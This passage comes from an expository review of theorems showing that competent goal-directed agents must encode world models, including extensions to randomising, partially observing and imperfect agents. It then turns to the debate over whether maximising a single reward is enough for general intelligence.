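Each try takes two sub-goals, one for taking the door from the workshop and one for ending up in the storeroom or failing to. Counting the first move, ten tries make a goal of depth 21, and $N$ tries make one of depth $2N+1$. Each possible order of successes and failures is a separate sequence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) represents each sequence as a string of ones and zeros. Ten tries give 1,024 strings. "At most seven" joins 968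 of them with "or", and "more than seven" joins the other 56.

The best chance of winning each bet has to be known exactly, and a thought experiment supplies it. Give the robot an extra action that returns it to the workshop instantly from anywhere. An extra option cannot lower its best chance of success. With this option the robot has no reason to do anything but try the door, return and try again, so the chance of exactly $r$ successes is that of $r$ heads in ten tosses of a biased coin:

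$$\binom{10}{r}\,0.7^{\,r}\,0.3^{\,10-r}$$

A robot without the extra action can do equally well, because it gets back to the workshop eventually and the goal sets no deadline. Adding up these chances gives the odds for both bets:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ | Chance of more than $k$ | Lowest $\delta$ at which the agent could take the worse bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
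| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.82 |

A perfect robot always takes the better bet. As the observer raises $k$ from 0, the robot chooses the workshop door until $k$ reaches 7, then switches to the dock-room door. It switches at 7 only if the probability lies between about 0.645 and 0.741, and the observer can estimate the probability as 0.7 by dividing 7 by the ten tries. With 100 tries, the range would be about 0.01 wide.

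The last column covers imperfect robots. At $k = 7$, the worse bet has at most a 0.38 chance of success, compared with 0.62 for the better one, so a robot that takes it achieves at most 62% of the best success rate. A robot with $\delta$ below 0.38 must do better than that, and the mistake at $k = 6$ would lower its success rate even further relative to the best. It must therefore switch exactly where the perfect robot does. Even a robot with $\delta = 0.8$, which is guaranteed only a fifth of the best success rate, has to switch at 6, 7 or 8. The robot that always leaves through the dock-room door, like the thermostat that always heats, does much worse. At $k = 0$ it bets that the door will fail ten times in a row, which has about a six in a million chance of happening.

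The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let $k^*$ be the first value at which the agent switches. One step earlier it still bet on at least $k^*$ successes, so that bet's chance was at least $1-\delta$ times the chance of the alternative. Since the two chances add up to 1,

$$P(X \ge k^*) \;\ge\; \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}$$

where $X$ is the number of successes in $N$ tries. That number has an average of $NP$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{NP(1-P)}$. Chebyshev's inequality, in its one-sided form, limits the chance of landing $t$ or more standard deviations above the average to $1/(1+t^2)$. Both conditions can hold only if $t^2$ is at most $1/(1-\delta)$. The same argument from the other side limits how early the agent can switch, so

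$$|k^* - NP| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{NP(1-P)}{1-\delta}}$$

Dividing by $N$ and then substituting $(n-1)/2$ for $N$ gives the theorem. The bound is loose. For ten tries and a perfect agent, it allows an error of 0.145, although the switch narrows the probability to a range less than 0.1 wide.

If a transition is certain or impossible, $P(1-P)$ is zero and the procedure recovers it exactly, because an agent with $\delta$ below 1 never chooses an outcome that cannot happen over one that can. An observer who knows that every door in the building is either open or locked therefore needs only a goal of depth three for each door, with a single try at opening it. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state produces the complete set of transition probabilities. The robot never has to carry out these errands, because the observer needs only its first move.

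The agent doesn't have to be good at every goal. For each transition, the proof uses about as many goals as there are tries, all following the same pattern. Each answer provides at most one bit of information. New goals keep adding bits, whereas the optimal policy for one reward provides only a fixed number.

### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that some agents need no world model. Suppose the robot is given only goals that it must reach in its next move, such as "be in the storeroom or the lobby after one move". It can act optimally for all of them by using a list of the best action for each starting room and set of target rooms. They show that this list does not narrow the possible values of any individual transition probability.

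If every action in a world has the same effect, all choices are equally good, so any list describes an optimal policy. This is true whether the chance of ending up in the storeroom is 0.01 or 0.99. Someone who has only the list cannot rule out such a world, and so cannot rule out any value between 0 and 1 for that chance.

The list gives some information. If the left door is listed for reaching the storeroom, it is at least as likely to lead there as the right one. But the list shows only how the actions compare with each other. The chances for the left and right doors could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01. The ten-try goals give more information because they test one door against a fixed scale. At $k = 6$ the robot's choice shows whether its chance of getting through is above or below 0.645, and at $k = 7$ whether it is above or below 0.741.

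This result shows that for success to imply a world model, the goals must be varied and also extend over several steps, so that success depends on how likely each outcome is and not just on which action is best. Variety alone is not enough, since the robot with the list can be sent to any set of neighbouring rooms.

### Recovering a model from agents that sometimes fail

Real agents are unlikely to satisfy the theorem's condition. They may do well at most goals of a given depth and fail a few completely, which makes $\delta$ equal to 1 and the bound useless. Richens and colleagues therefore tested experimentally whether they could still recover a world model from an agent that is competent only on average.

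They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. Their agents learned about it from between 500 and 10,000 random moves, so the longest training tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average. They trained ten agents for each length of training and then applied a simpler version of the procedure to them. This version gives the agent a goal it can meet with either a run of successes or a run of failures, such as "succeed five times in a row or fail three times in a row", and lengthens one run until the agent changes its choice. At that point the two runs are about equally likely, which gives an equation for the transition probability.

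The average error in the recovered probabilities fell with longer training and, up to a point, with deeper questions:

| Random moves in training | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed at least one goal completely at every depth tested, but recovery still worked. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals at the same average failure rate. The error fell roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the depth they could handle, which matches the rate at which the theorem's error bound shrinks. Within each row, the improvement nearly stops after depth 50, probably because the remaining error is in what the agent has learned, and finer questions only reveal that more precisely.

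The experiment is weaker evidence for the wider claim than it may appear, because all the agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its random moves and planned with the estimates. The recovery procedure used only their choices, so the experiment shows that a world model can be read from behaviour, even when the behaviour is flawed. But to test whether agents acquire a model without being built to, researchers would have to apply the procedure to agents trained without an explicit one.

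### Goal, policy and model

The theorem completes a set of three related problems, which Richens and colleagues call a conceptual triad. Each starts with two of the same three things, a model of the environment, a goal and a policy, and looks for the missing one:

| Problem | Given | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Model and policy | Goal |
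| Recovering a world model | Goal and policy | Model |

A planner can work out a robot's route from a floor plan and a destination. An observer who has the floor plan and the route can try to infer the destination, which is the aim of inverse reinforcement learning. An observer who has the destination and the route learns something about the floor plan. One example is rarely enough for either inference. The observer needs to see optimal behaviour in several environments to identify a reward fully, and for several goals to identify an environment fully.

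Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to artificial general intelligence. Model-free methods are attractive partly because accurate models of complicated environments are hard to learn, and robot-control systems such as PaLM-E and RT-2 perform well without an explicit one. If the theorem applies, these methods avoid less of this difficulty than they seem to. The transition probabilities can be computed from the policy of any agent that meets the bound, so the agent must have learned them in training, even if its engineers didn't intend it to. Richens and colleagues see this as a reason to concentrate on learning good world models directly.

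The slogan is stronger than the theorem, which establishes what a competent agent's policy must contain but not how the agent acquired it. Someone could train a goal-conditioned policy by trial and error, never estimate a transition probability, and end up with an agent that meets the bound. By the theorem, that policy would contain a model, even though its training was model-free in the ordinary sense. The theorem does rule out becoming competent at many multi-step goals while staying ignorant of how the world works. It therefore supports the information reading of the requirement, but is not evidence for or against the component reading.

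That result is still substantial, and it differs from Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem. A thermostat that always heats satisfies their definition, but no constant policy can achieve a usefully low failure rate on the ten-try goals. The recovered probabilities also match the actual environment's within a stated error, so the result does not depend on whether an observer is willing to describe the agent as having beliefs.

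Richens and colleagues suggest that the theorem could explain why systems trained on many simple tasks sometimes succeed at tasks they were never trained on. The goals in the proof are simple either-or tasks, but competence at them is enough to determine the environment's transition probabilities, and a planner with those probabilities could work out a policy for any other goal in the same environment. This explanation works only if the agent itself can use the information in its policy. A robot that just looks up doors in a list could not do this, because the list would have no entry for a new kind of goal.

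The theorem also implies that an agent can be reliably competent at long tasks only in an environment whose workings can be learned, and that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning those workings. The proof assumes a small, fully visible world whose probabilities never change, and Richens and colleagues expect stricter limits in realistic ones.

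## How far the proof reaches when its assumptions are relaxed

Richens and colleagues proved their theorem for an agent that never randomises, sees the full state of its world and keeps its failure rate within a single bound on every goal up to a given depth. Few real agents meet all of these conditions. Other researchers have since proved versions that drop one or more of the conditions, usually with a weaker conclusion.

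### Agents that randomise

Suppose the four-room robot tosses a coin to decide which way to leave the lobby. The observer wins exactly one of its two bets on the sticking door, so the robot succeeds half the time no matter how the door behaves. It therefore achieves at least half the best possible success rate on every such goal, and the observer can learn nothing about the door from its choices.

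Cifuentes rules this out by assuming a failure rate $\delta$ below 1/2, and proves that an agent that randomises must then contain the transition probabilities too. The observer now has to find out how often the agent picks each bet. An agent that picks the better bet no more than half the time wins at most half the time. That is good enough only if the better bet's chance of winning is at most $1/(2(1-\delta))$, which is 0.625 when $\delta$ is 0.2. For the door that opens on 70% of tries, the better bet has a chance of 0.65 at $k = 6$, 0.62 at $k = 7$ and 0.85 at $k = 8$. The robot must favour the workshop door at 6 and the dock-room door at 8, but it can favour either door at 7. A robot with the same failure rate that never randomised would have to switch at exactly 7. The error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of tries, but the constants are larger. Cifuentes compares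 this to computer science, where solving a problem with a randomised method often requires less insight than solving it with a deterministic one.

Much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Cifuentes uses goals that join only two sequences, such as "get through the door three times in a row, or fail once", as Richens and colleagues did in their experiments. If the robot gets through the door 70% of the time, three successes have a chance of 0.34 and a single failure 0.30, so a perfect robot goes for the successes. If the observer asks for four successes, their chance drops to 0.24 and the robot switches. Those two choices place the probability between 0.68 and 0.72, a narrower range than the ten-try goals gave, with goals less than half as deep. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks on the order of $\log n / n$ as the depth $n$ grows, which for deep goals is faster than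 $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### Success on average

Richens and colleagues showed by experiment, but did not prove, that an observer can recover a model from an agent that fails some goals completely. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of this result for agents that do well only on average and may randomise.

The argument starts from a single bet. If the better option wins with probability $u_1$ and the worse with probability $u_2$, an agent that picks the worse one with probability $w$ falls short of the best success rate by the fraction

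$$\delta = w\,\frac{u_1 - u_2}{u_1}$$

At $k = 6$ the two chances are 0.65 and 0.35, so the shortfall is $0.46w$. An observer who knows that the robot falls short by 5% on this goal can conclude that it takes the worse bet about 11% of the time. When the options are nearly equal, a low shortfall says little about $w$. But with many tries only a small share of thresholds are close calls, and the observer can average over all of them. One form of the resulting bound, for goals with $N$ tries and an average shortfall of $\bar\delta$, is

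$$\text{average error} \;\le\; \frac{1.73}{\sqrt{N}} + 1.5\,\bar\delta + O(1/N)$$

Unlike the original bound, this one does not shrink to zero as the goals get deeper, because a robot may have a low average shortfall and still know nothing about a few of its doors. The average also covers only the bets used in the proof, and the robot's average shortfall on the errands people give it could be quite different.

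### Agents that cannot see everything

Cifuentes extends the theorem for randomising agents to agents that see only part of the state. If all four rooms look identical to the robot, it can still do as well as any other robot on the ten-try goals by choosing the right first move and then wandering at random. The goals set no deadline, so it will eventually try the sticking door ten times. Only the first move matters, and to choose it correctly for every threshold, the robot must encode the probability that the door sticks.

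But the goals refer to the real rooms, so the robot can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the robot observes, a robot in this building could be optimal without knowing anything about the doors. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. The theorem doesn't explain how a robot that cannot tell the rooms apart would learn that one door opens on 70% of tries.

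Nayebi instead defines the world model by what the agent will observe. A *test* is a series of actions and a set of observations that count as success, such as "take the left door twice and see the charging light". The agent bets on whether the test will succeed, based on everything it has seen and done. If its average regret is low, it must usually pick the more likely outcome, except when the two outcomes are almost equally likely.

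An observer cannot always recover the probabilities from such bets, even if the agent is perfect. Nayebi constructs two worlds, each with four hidden states, in which the best bet on every test is the same although the probabilities differ. Suppose the door between the dock room and the storeroom is either locked for good or open for good, and the robot's evidence makes it 60% likely to be open. If the robot tries the door ten times, all ten tries will succeed or all ten will fail, so it should bet on success whether it will try once or ten times. It should make the same bets if the door were 90% likely to be open. Repeated tries let the observer measure the probability for the sticking door because each try was independent, but here the first try determines the result of all the others.

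Nayebi solves this by letting the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The point where it starts to prefer the lottery reveals how likely it thinks success is, much as Wentworth's varied errands forced the robot to write down the chance that the door was locked. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error is at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$, where $\bar\delta$ is the agent's average regret. With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one with an average regret of 1%.

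The bets also show what an agent must remember. Suppose the robot hears someone lock the door on Monday and unlock it on Tuesday, and afterwards has the same view from the dock room on both days. If its memory is also in the same state on both days, it must bet the same way. If it bets with probability $q$ that the door will open, it makes the wrong bet with probability $q$ on Monday and $1-q$ on Tuesday, which add up to 1. If the right bet would have won 90% of the time on each day, the robot's average shortfall over the two days is at least 44%. An agent whose overall shortfall is below 4.4% therefore can't be confusing such histories in a tenth of its tests.

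Unlike Wentworth's theorem, this one does not assume perfect play or the smallest possible memory, so its conclusion is weaker. The memory must distinguish histories that call for opposite bets by a clear margin, but it need not contain any probabilities.

### Competence at some goals only

Competence at every goal is probably the least realistic of the original assumptions. Suppose a robot completes an errand 90% as often as the best policy would. If it must complete the errand seven times, returning to its starting point in between, its success rate falls to at most $0.9^7$, or 48%, of the best policy's. Lu and colleagues use this argument to prove that no imperfect agent without memory can stay within a single failure rate at every goal depth. The result applies to deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and the goal. As goals get deeper, such an agent will eventually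 stop meeting the original theorem's condition if it is imperfect.

Lu and colleagues propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Their bets compare neighbouring counts, such as getting through the door exactly 70 times in 100 tries or exactly 71 times. If the agent never randomises and has a failure rate $\delta$ below 1/2 on these bets, then

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

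With 100 tries, a failure rate of 1% and a true probability of 0.7, the error is at most 0.007, compared with 0.046 under the original bound. With a failure rate of 20%, the new bound is looser, at 0.078 compared with 0.051 for the original. The new bound's second term does not shrink with more tries, because exactly 70 successes and exactly 71 are almost equally likely and a robot loses little by choosing the wrong one.

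To certify a transition, the tester checks whether its true probability lies within the range that the agent's choices imply. The tester must therefore already know that probability, for example from a simulator or logs. The method is an audit of the agent, which is how Lu and colleagues present it.

An observer also can't assume that the agent is competent. A robot that pushes at a locked door every morning looks sensible to anyone who thinks the door is usually open. Any model of the world in which a failing agent appears competent must get at least one transition wrong, by at least an amount that can be calculated.

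An experiment in a maze of 625 cells tested whether agents can rely on certified transitions. The agents planned routes using models they had built from limited experience. When the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agents collected the key and opened the door by nearly the shortest route. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agents often got stuck in loops. The experiment shows that certification can find the accurate parts of a model. It does not show that agents trained in other ways have a model, because the agents tested had explicit ones.

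"World models in pieces" means that competence at a set of goals guarantees knowledge of only the transitions those goals test. If a new goal can be reached through those transitions, the agent has the information it needs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this when the only route runs through a door that no earlier goal tested. An agent that could handle arbitrary goals would need every piece, while one that is competent at most of the errands in its building may lack some.

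Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, choose the pieces differently. An *affordance* is an action that will have its intended result in the present state. Picking up a block is an affordance when the gripper is next to the block, but not when it is across the room. They prove that an agent competent at long tasks built from such actions has a *partial model*, one that predicts the results of those actions only. The proof allows the agent to fail some goals completely, as long as this is rare. For example, if the agent's success probability is within 0.1 of the best possible on 95% of goals of depth 100, the chance that a recovered probability is off by more than about 0.105 is at most 3%.

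That figure depends on the assumption that failures on different goals are independent. Real failures are likely to cluster, because a robot that knows nothing about one door will probably fail most of the bets about it.

Partial models can also greatly reduce the search that planning requires. If a task takes six steps and the robot has 40 possible actions at each, blind search may need about four billion attempts. With five afforded actions at each step, it needs about 16,000. If the short list leaves out an action that the task requires, the search never succeeds, so Khetarpal and colleagues add a small chance of trying the other actions. They prove that, for six steps, a version that adjusts this chance automatically needs at most about 41 times as many attempts as the best fixed chance.

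The researchers tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that had to move three blocks close together, with a language model predicting the result of each action. When the robot searched over all actions, it found no solution within the limit of four simulated searches. When the language model first listed the afforded actions, the robot found a solution after 2.75 searches on average and completed the task in five steps. With a perfect list, it needed two steps. The advantage persisted with five and seven blocks, though each result is an average of only four runs. The experiment supports the claim about search but is not evidence for the theorem, because the researchers built the partial model themselves rather than recovering it from a competent agent's choices.

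### New environments in place of new goals

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) keeps the goal fixed and varies the environment, the reverse of the setup discussed so far.

The environment is modelled as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. Someone then intervenes, for example by fixing a variable at a value or adding noise to it, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must decide well without retraining. In the paper's example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't relearn the job by making random decisions and watching the results. To judge who is at risk, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects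 the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent decides optimally under all such interventions and random mixtures of them, an observer can recover the whole network of variables that influence the outcome, including variables the agent never sees. The observer mixes two interventions in varying proportions and notes where the agent changes its decision, much as the observer of the sticking door raised $k$ until the robot switched. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition that an agent that can control an outcome under many disturbances must know what causes the outcome, what causes those causes, and so on. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to its regret, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

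The theorem holds for almost all environments. It fails if, for example, a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average, because no intervention on that variable would then affect the best decision. Such exceptions require an exact balance among the environment's probabilities, which has zero chance of occurring if the probabilities are picked at random.

Richens and colleagues later compared this result with their theorem about goals and concluded that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving goals in a fixed one. Suppose a warning lamp in the storeroom is lit whenever the door is locked. The lock may switch on the lamp, or the lamp's circuit may hold the lock shut, and the robot can't touch either. Both kinds of wiring produce the same transition probabilities, so the robot can plan every errand perfectly without knowing which is right.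 But if an engineer removes the bulb, the door unlocks under the second kind of wiring and stays locked under the first. A robot that has to cope with such changes must know whether the lock controls the lamp or the lamp's circuit controls the lock.

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with the causal model can also work out a good policy for any other objective that depends on the same variables. So an agent that has to pursue a single goal in enough different environments can need a model that would serve many goals.

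Richens and Everitt's proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which is true of a diagnosis but not of a robot opening doors. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version for agents whose actions do change their environment, and applies it to sequences of decisions with partial observation. The assumption that the agent is robust to interventions on every variable is harder to relax. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer interventions would still reveal part of the network.

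### Objections to the theorems

The goals in these proofs seem designed to extract probabilities. They amount to bets on how often something will happen, whereas people usually give robots tasks such as fetching parcels. Richens and colleagues reply that many other sets of tasks would probably work as well. They also give a more natural example, a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine or look for an engineer. Its best choice depends on how likely each step of the repair is to work, so ordinary jobs also involve bets of this kind.

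But a single choice between repairing the machine and finding an engineer shows only which has the better chance. To estimate a probability precisely, the observer needs many finely graded alternatives, and nobody has shown that everyday tasks supply them. If all the errands share one threshold, the agent needs only one bit, like the robot's note about the lock. Nayebi accepts that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. The theorems therefore support a stricter requirement when the goals are more varied.

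The theorem also leaves open whether an agent plans with the information in its policy. If Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent acts competently by the standards of its own model, whether or not that model is accurate, the same procedure recovers that model. But this version assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, so it can't be used to prove either claim.

Evidence that an agent uses its world model has to come from its internals. Richens and Everitt discuss a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to fit the altered position, even for positions outside its training data. The network was therefore using its representation of the board, although predicting legal moves is a much narrower task than planning for arbitrary goals.

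The most important objection for continual learning is that Richens and colleagues assume transition probabilities that never change. An agent in such a world could learn them once, stop learning and still satisfy the theorem. They do say that "some amount of online learning will be necessary" in domains too complex to model in advance. This is a reasonable inference from how hard the real world is to learn, but they don't prove it. The causal theorem doesn't prove it either, because although its environments change, the agent is told what has changed and adapts using knowledge it already has.

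Nayebi comes closest with a corollary of the memory theorem, about worlds that switch between hidden regimes. If a switch reverses the best bet on some test, an agent with low enough regret must remember which regime it is in. For instance, the robot would have to remember whether it last found the door locked. However, the regimes follow fixed rules, which the agent could have learned before deployment. A network with frozen weights and a long enough record of recent events could meet this condition without further training.

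## Whether maximising a single reward could be enough

The theorems on agents with many goals leave open how the agent became competent. Its engineers might have trained it on thousands of tasks, or rewarded it for one thing in a world so complicated that it had to learn everything else along the way.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve the maximisation of reward, so a good enough reward-maximiser in a rich enough environment would acquire them. The paper distinguishes this hypothesis, which is about the abilities an agent acquires while pursuing a single goal, from the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that a reward can express any goal.

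### The squirrel and the kitchen robot

A squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them in wind and snow, choose hiding places, remember where it buried them and bluff other squirrels that might steal the nuts. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence therefore all serve one goal. A kitchen robot whose only reward is cleanliness has to recognise dirty utensils under clutter and glare, remember where they are, predict the next mess from what people are saying and encourage the children to be tidier.

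Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward matters little. A reward of 1 for each round pebble collected could lead an agent to study tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation that collects pebbles. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a variety of goals in different contexts, and argue that an agent can develop it by maximising one reward in one complex environment, because it keeps meeting new problems there. They also conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error would acquire this intelligence in practice.

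None of this excludes a world model, since Silver and colleagues list model-learning and planning among the ways to maximise reward and leave the design of the agent open. They also argue that an agent must keep learning from the life it actually has, because what it might need to know far exceeds what it can store. Someone born in the Arctic, for example, needs to know about ice and polar bears, while someone born in Africa may need to know about savannah and lions. But Silver and colleagues reject the view that each ability needs its own training objective, and their theory gives no special role to knowledge that is separate from the agent's goal.

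Brooks's 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation" is a more direct challenge to world models. Brooks built robots from layers of simple controllers that connected sensors to motors, such as one layer that steered away from obstacles and another that made the robot wander. He thought AI researchers had designed tidy internal models and then assumed that sensors could fill them in. He was arguing against an objective model with an entry for every object in the world. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review of the paper, recounts his later remark that critics often accused him of advocating no representation at all.

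A robot of Brooks's type would cope well with the locked door in the four-room building. It would sense the lock, turn round and try another way, with no outdated floor plan to correct. But it couldn't sense from the lobby that a door two rooms away is locked, so it couldn't choose the better route from there. The theorem on many goals also implies that it would need a model of the building to be competent at sufficiently many multi-step errands. Brooks's approach works best when the sensors can detect whatever matters for the next action.

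### Does one reward demand many sub-goals?

In the four-room building, eight stored values are enough to get the robot to its dock. But suppose the building has forty floors, people move the dock, trolleys block the corridors and the lifts need a pass. To stay charged, the robot might have to read signs, ask for help and learn when the cleaners go home. Silver and colleagues argue that the number of sub-goals can grow with the complexity of the world.

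An agent that learns more abilities to maximise a single reward won't necessarily become generally intelligent. Squirrels live in the same natural world as people and satisfy their hunger without language or mathematics. Silver and colleagues could reply that squirrels have small brains and are far from the best possible maximisers of their reward. Their hypothesis that reward is enough would then be about much more capable agents, and the squirrel would only illustrate it.

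"Reward is Enough" uses AlphaZero as its main evidence. AlphaZero's only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In Go it learned new openings, how to balance attack against defence, and how to play safe when ahead. The same algorithm learned other skills in chess. This shows that one reward can produce many abilities, at least in a board game. But those abilities can depend closely on the reward. For example, playing safe when ahead would be a weakness if the goal were to win by as many points as possible.

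In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), the data scientist Herbert Roitblat calls Silver and colleagues' thesis so vague that it is almost meaningless. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and they measure success by reward. Roitblat objects that they then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward, much as the doctor in Molière's play explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

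The charge of triviality is fair to part of "Reward is enough". Silver and colleagues accept that any behaviour can be described as maximising some reward, so describing an ability this way explains little about it. But they also make a stronger claim, that an agent maximising a reward chosen without language or planning in mind would still learn both. That claim could be false, and it would count against it if an agent trained in a rich world became very good at collecting pebbles but never learned to plan.

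Roitblat's second objection is that reward only selects among options and cannot create them. A mouse in a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however useful that would be. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a way to search possible moves and an output limited to legal types of move, so it never had to discover that it was playing a game. A reader replied in a comment on the article that nobody in this debate believes in a blank slate, and that survival and reproduction shaped the learning mechanisms that animals inherit. Silver and colleagues also say that some knowledge must be innate, since a newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it can learn to. These replies answer the charge that reward has to start from nothing, but they also mean that the thesis depends on a good starting point, which evolution took millions of years to produce in animals.

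### Enough in principle and enough in practice

Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they note that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Byrnes (2021), in *Reward Is Not Enough*, argues that this gap matters because the paper conflates two processes. Byrnes considers the claim trivially true if "maximising reward" means evolution selecting for reproductive success, since evolution did produce human intelligence, but mostly false if it means an individual brain learning from one reward signal during its life.

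His main example is a songbird that has to learn its song and decide how long to practise. A circuit in its brain scores the song. Suppose, with invented numbers, the score runs from 0 to 10 and an hour of foraging is worth 5.

If a bird's reward for singing equals its score, a beginner that scores 1 goes foraging and never improves, while an expert that scores 9 keeps practising though it has almost nothing left to learn. If the reward is 10 minus the score, the beginner practises and the expert forages, as they should. But the beginner now earns more for singing badly, so it learns to sing worse. Rewarding improvement doesn't work either, because a bird that gains a tenth of a point per hour earns more by foraging, even though slow learners need the most practice.

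The solution is to send different signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the voice gets a higher reward for a better song, and the part that allocates time gets a higher reward for practising when the song is poor. Byrnes says that this solution evolved, and bases the account on *A hypothesis for basal ganglia-dependent reinforcement learning in the songbird* (Fee and Goldberg, 2011). Kasdin and Duffy (2025) have since reported evidence that birds learn natural song through reinforcement by dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, without any external reward such as food. Their evidence supports the signal for song quality but doesn't test how birds decide when to practise.

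A bird that maximised a single reward, its number of offspring, would in principle divide its time correctly between practising its song and eating, because a bird that sings badly finds no mate and a bird that never eats starves. But the offspring arrive after the bird has had to learn its song, so it cannot learn from them how long to practise. It would already need to know that practice improves a song and that a good song attracts mates, which is knowledge about how its world works. Byrnes similarly classes "don't die" as a goal that makes sense for a designer but is useless as a learning signal within one life.

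Byrnes's second example is more directly relevant to world models. Ned goes camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Suppose his brain then adjusts every connection to make such bad experiences less likely. He becomes less keen on camping, which is useful. But he also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

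The same could happen to a robot if its engineers penalised it whenever it detected a locked door and let the penalty change how it interpreted its sensors. It could avoid the penalty by classifying locked doors as open. If the penalty were for lost time instead, this mistake would increase the penalty, and reward could teach the robot to see accurately. The failure therefore requires a reward that the agent's own perception helps to calculate. Byrnes argues that brains avoid it by training different parts differently. Low-level sensory processing seems to learn by prediction alone, and the brainstem circuits that help calculate rewards seem to learn little or nothing. This is an argument for keeping knowledge separate from goals during training, whether or not they are separate in the finished agent.

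Byrnes expected Silver and colleagues to reply that a system with several learning signals is still reinforcement learning, only more sophisticated. Their paper is consistent with that reply, since it allows that an agent may learn to predict its observations to help it earn reward later, and that its internal reward may differ from the designer's goal as long as it serves that goal. But "reward is enough" then means only that one reward is enough to define the agent's purpose, not that the agent can learn everything it needs from that reward.

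### Could the agent take a new goal?

An agent that became highly capable by maximising a single reward might still be unable to use its abilities for other goals. Silver and colleagues discuss generalisation, but in their examples the agent's circumstances change while its goal stays the same. For example, a fruit-eating animal still wants fruit when it encounters new trees, is injured or lives through a drought.

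Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent that has observed only its current reward has no basis for adapting if that reward changes significantly. They recommend a *vector reward*, which has a separate number for each objective. A robot moving between four rooms, with one number for reaching the dock and another for reaching the storeroom, could use the same moves to learn the value of every door for both destinations. When it is given the parcel errand, it only has to switch from one set of values to the other.

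This is an advantage, but "no basis" is too strong. An agent that learned transition probabilities to maximise one reward could use them to plan for another, and Silver and colleagues allow for such agents. A vector reward prepares the agent only for the objectives on its list and combinations of them. If the list omits the workshop, the robot has not learned the value of going there. A world model is therefore more useful for arbitrary goals than a longer list of rewards.

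Vamplew and colleagues also argue that one number cannot express every trade-off between objectives. Suppose a cleaning robot can work in three ways, which score 10 for speed and 0 for quiet, 0 for speed and 10 for quiet, or 4 for each. Someone who wants the robot to be reasonably fast and reasonably quiet would choose the third, but maximising a weighted average never selects it, because one of the extremes always scores at least 5. Engineers could instead use the lower of the two scores as the reward, which is still a single number, so the example only shows a limit of weighted averages. The argument is stronger for preferences such as "any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any gain in speed", which no single number can represent if both quantities vary continuously.

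They also point out that animals have separate drives for food, water and social contact, whose relative importance changes with the animal's state, so that water matters more when the animal is thirsty. This suggests that evolution favoured separate objectives, although it doesn't prove that an artificial agent needs them.

Another defence of the single reward is that the engineers could reward the robot for completing whatever errand a worker has just given it. This would still be one reward, because the worker's words are part of what the robot observes. To maximise it, the robot would have to go to the storeroom, the workshop or the dock on request, so it would have a goal-conditioned policy. If the errands were varied enough and had several steps, the theorem on many goals would apply to it. Earning this reward requires the robot to follow changing instructions, which collecting pebbles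 does not obviously require. Whether an agent can take new goals therefore depends more on whether its reward has this requirement than on how many rewards it has.

### Where Silver and Sutton stood in 2025

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) repeat the claim that optimising one reward very effectively may be enough to produce broadly capable intelligence. But they accept that pursuing a single reward does not seem to give people a general-purpose AI that they can steer towards whatever they want.

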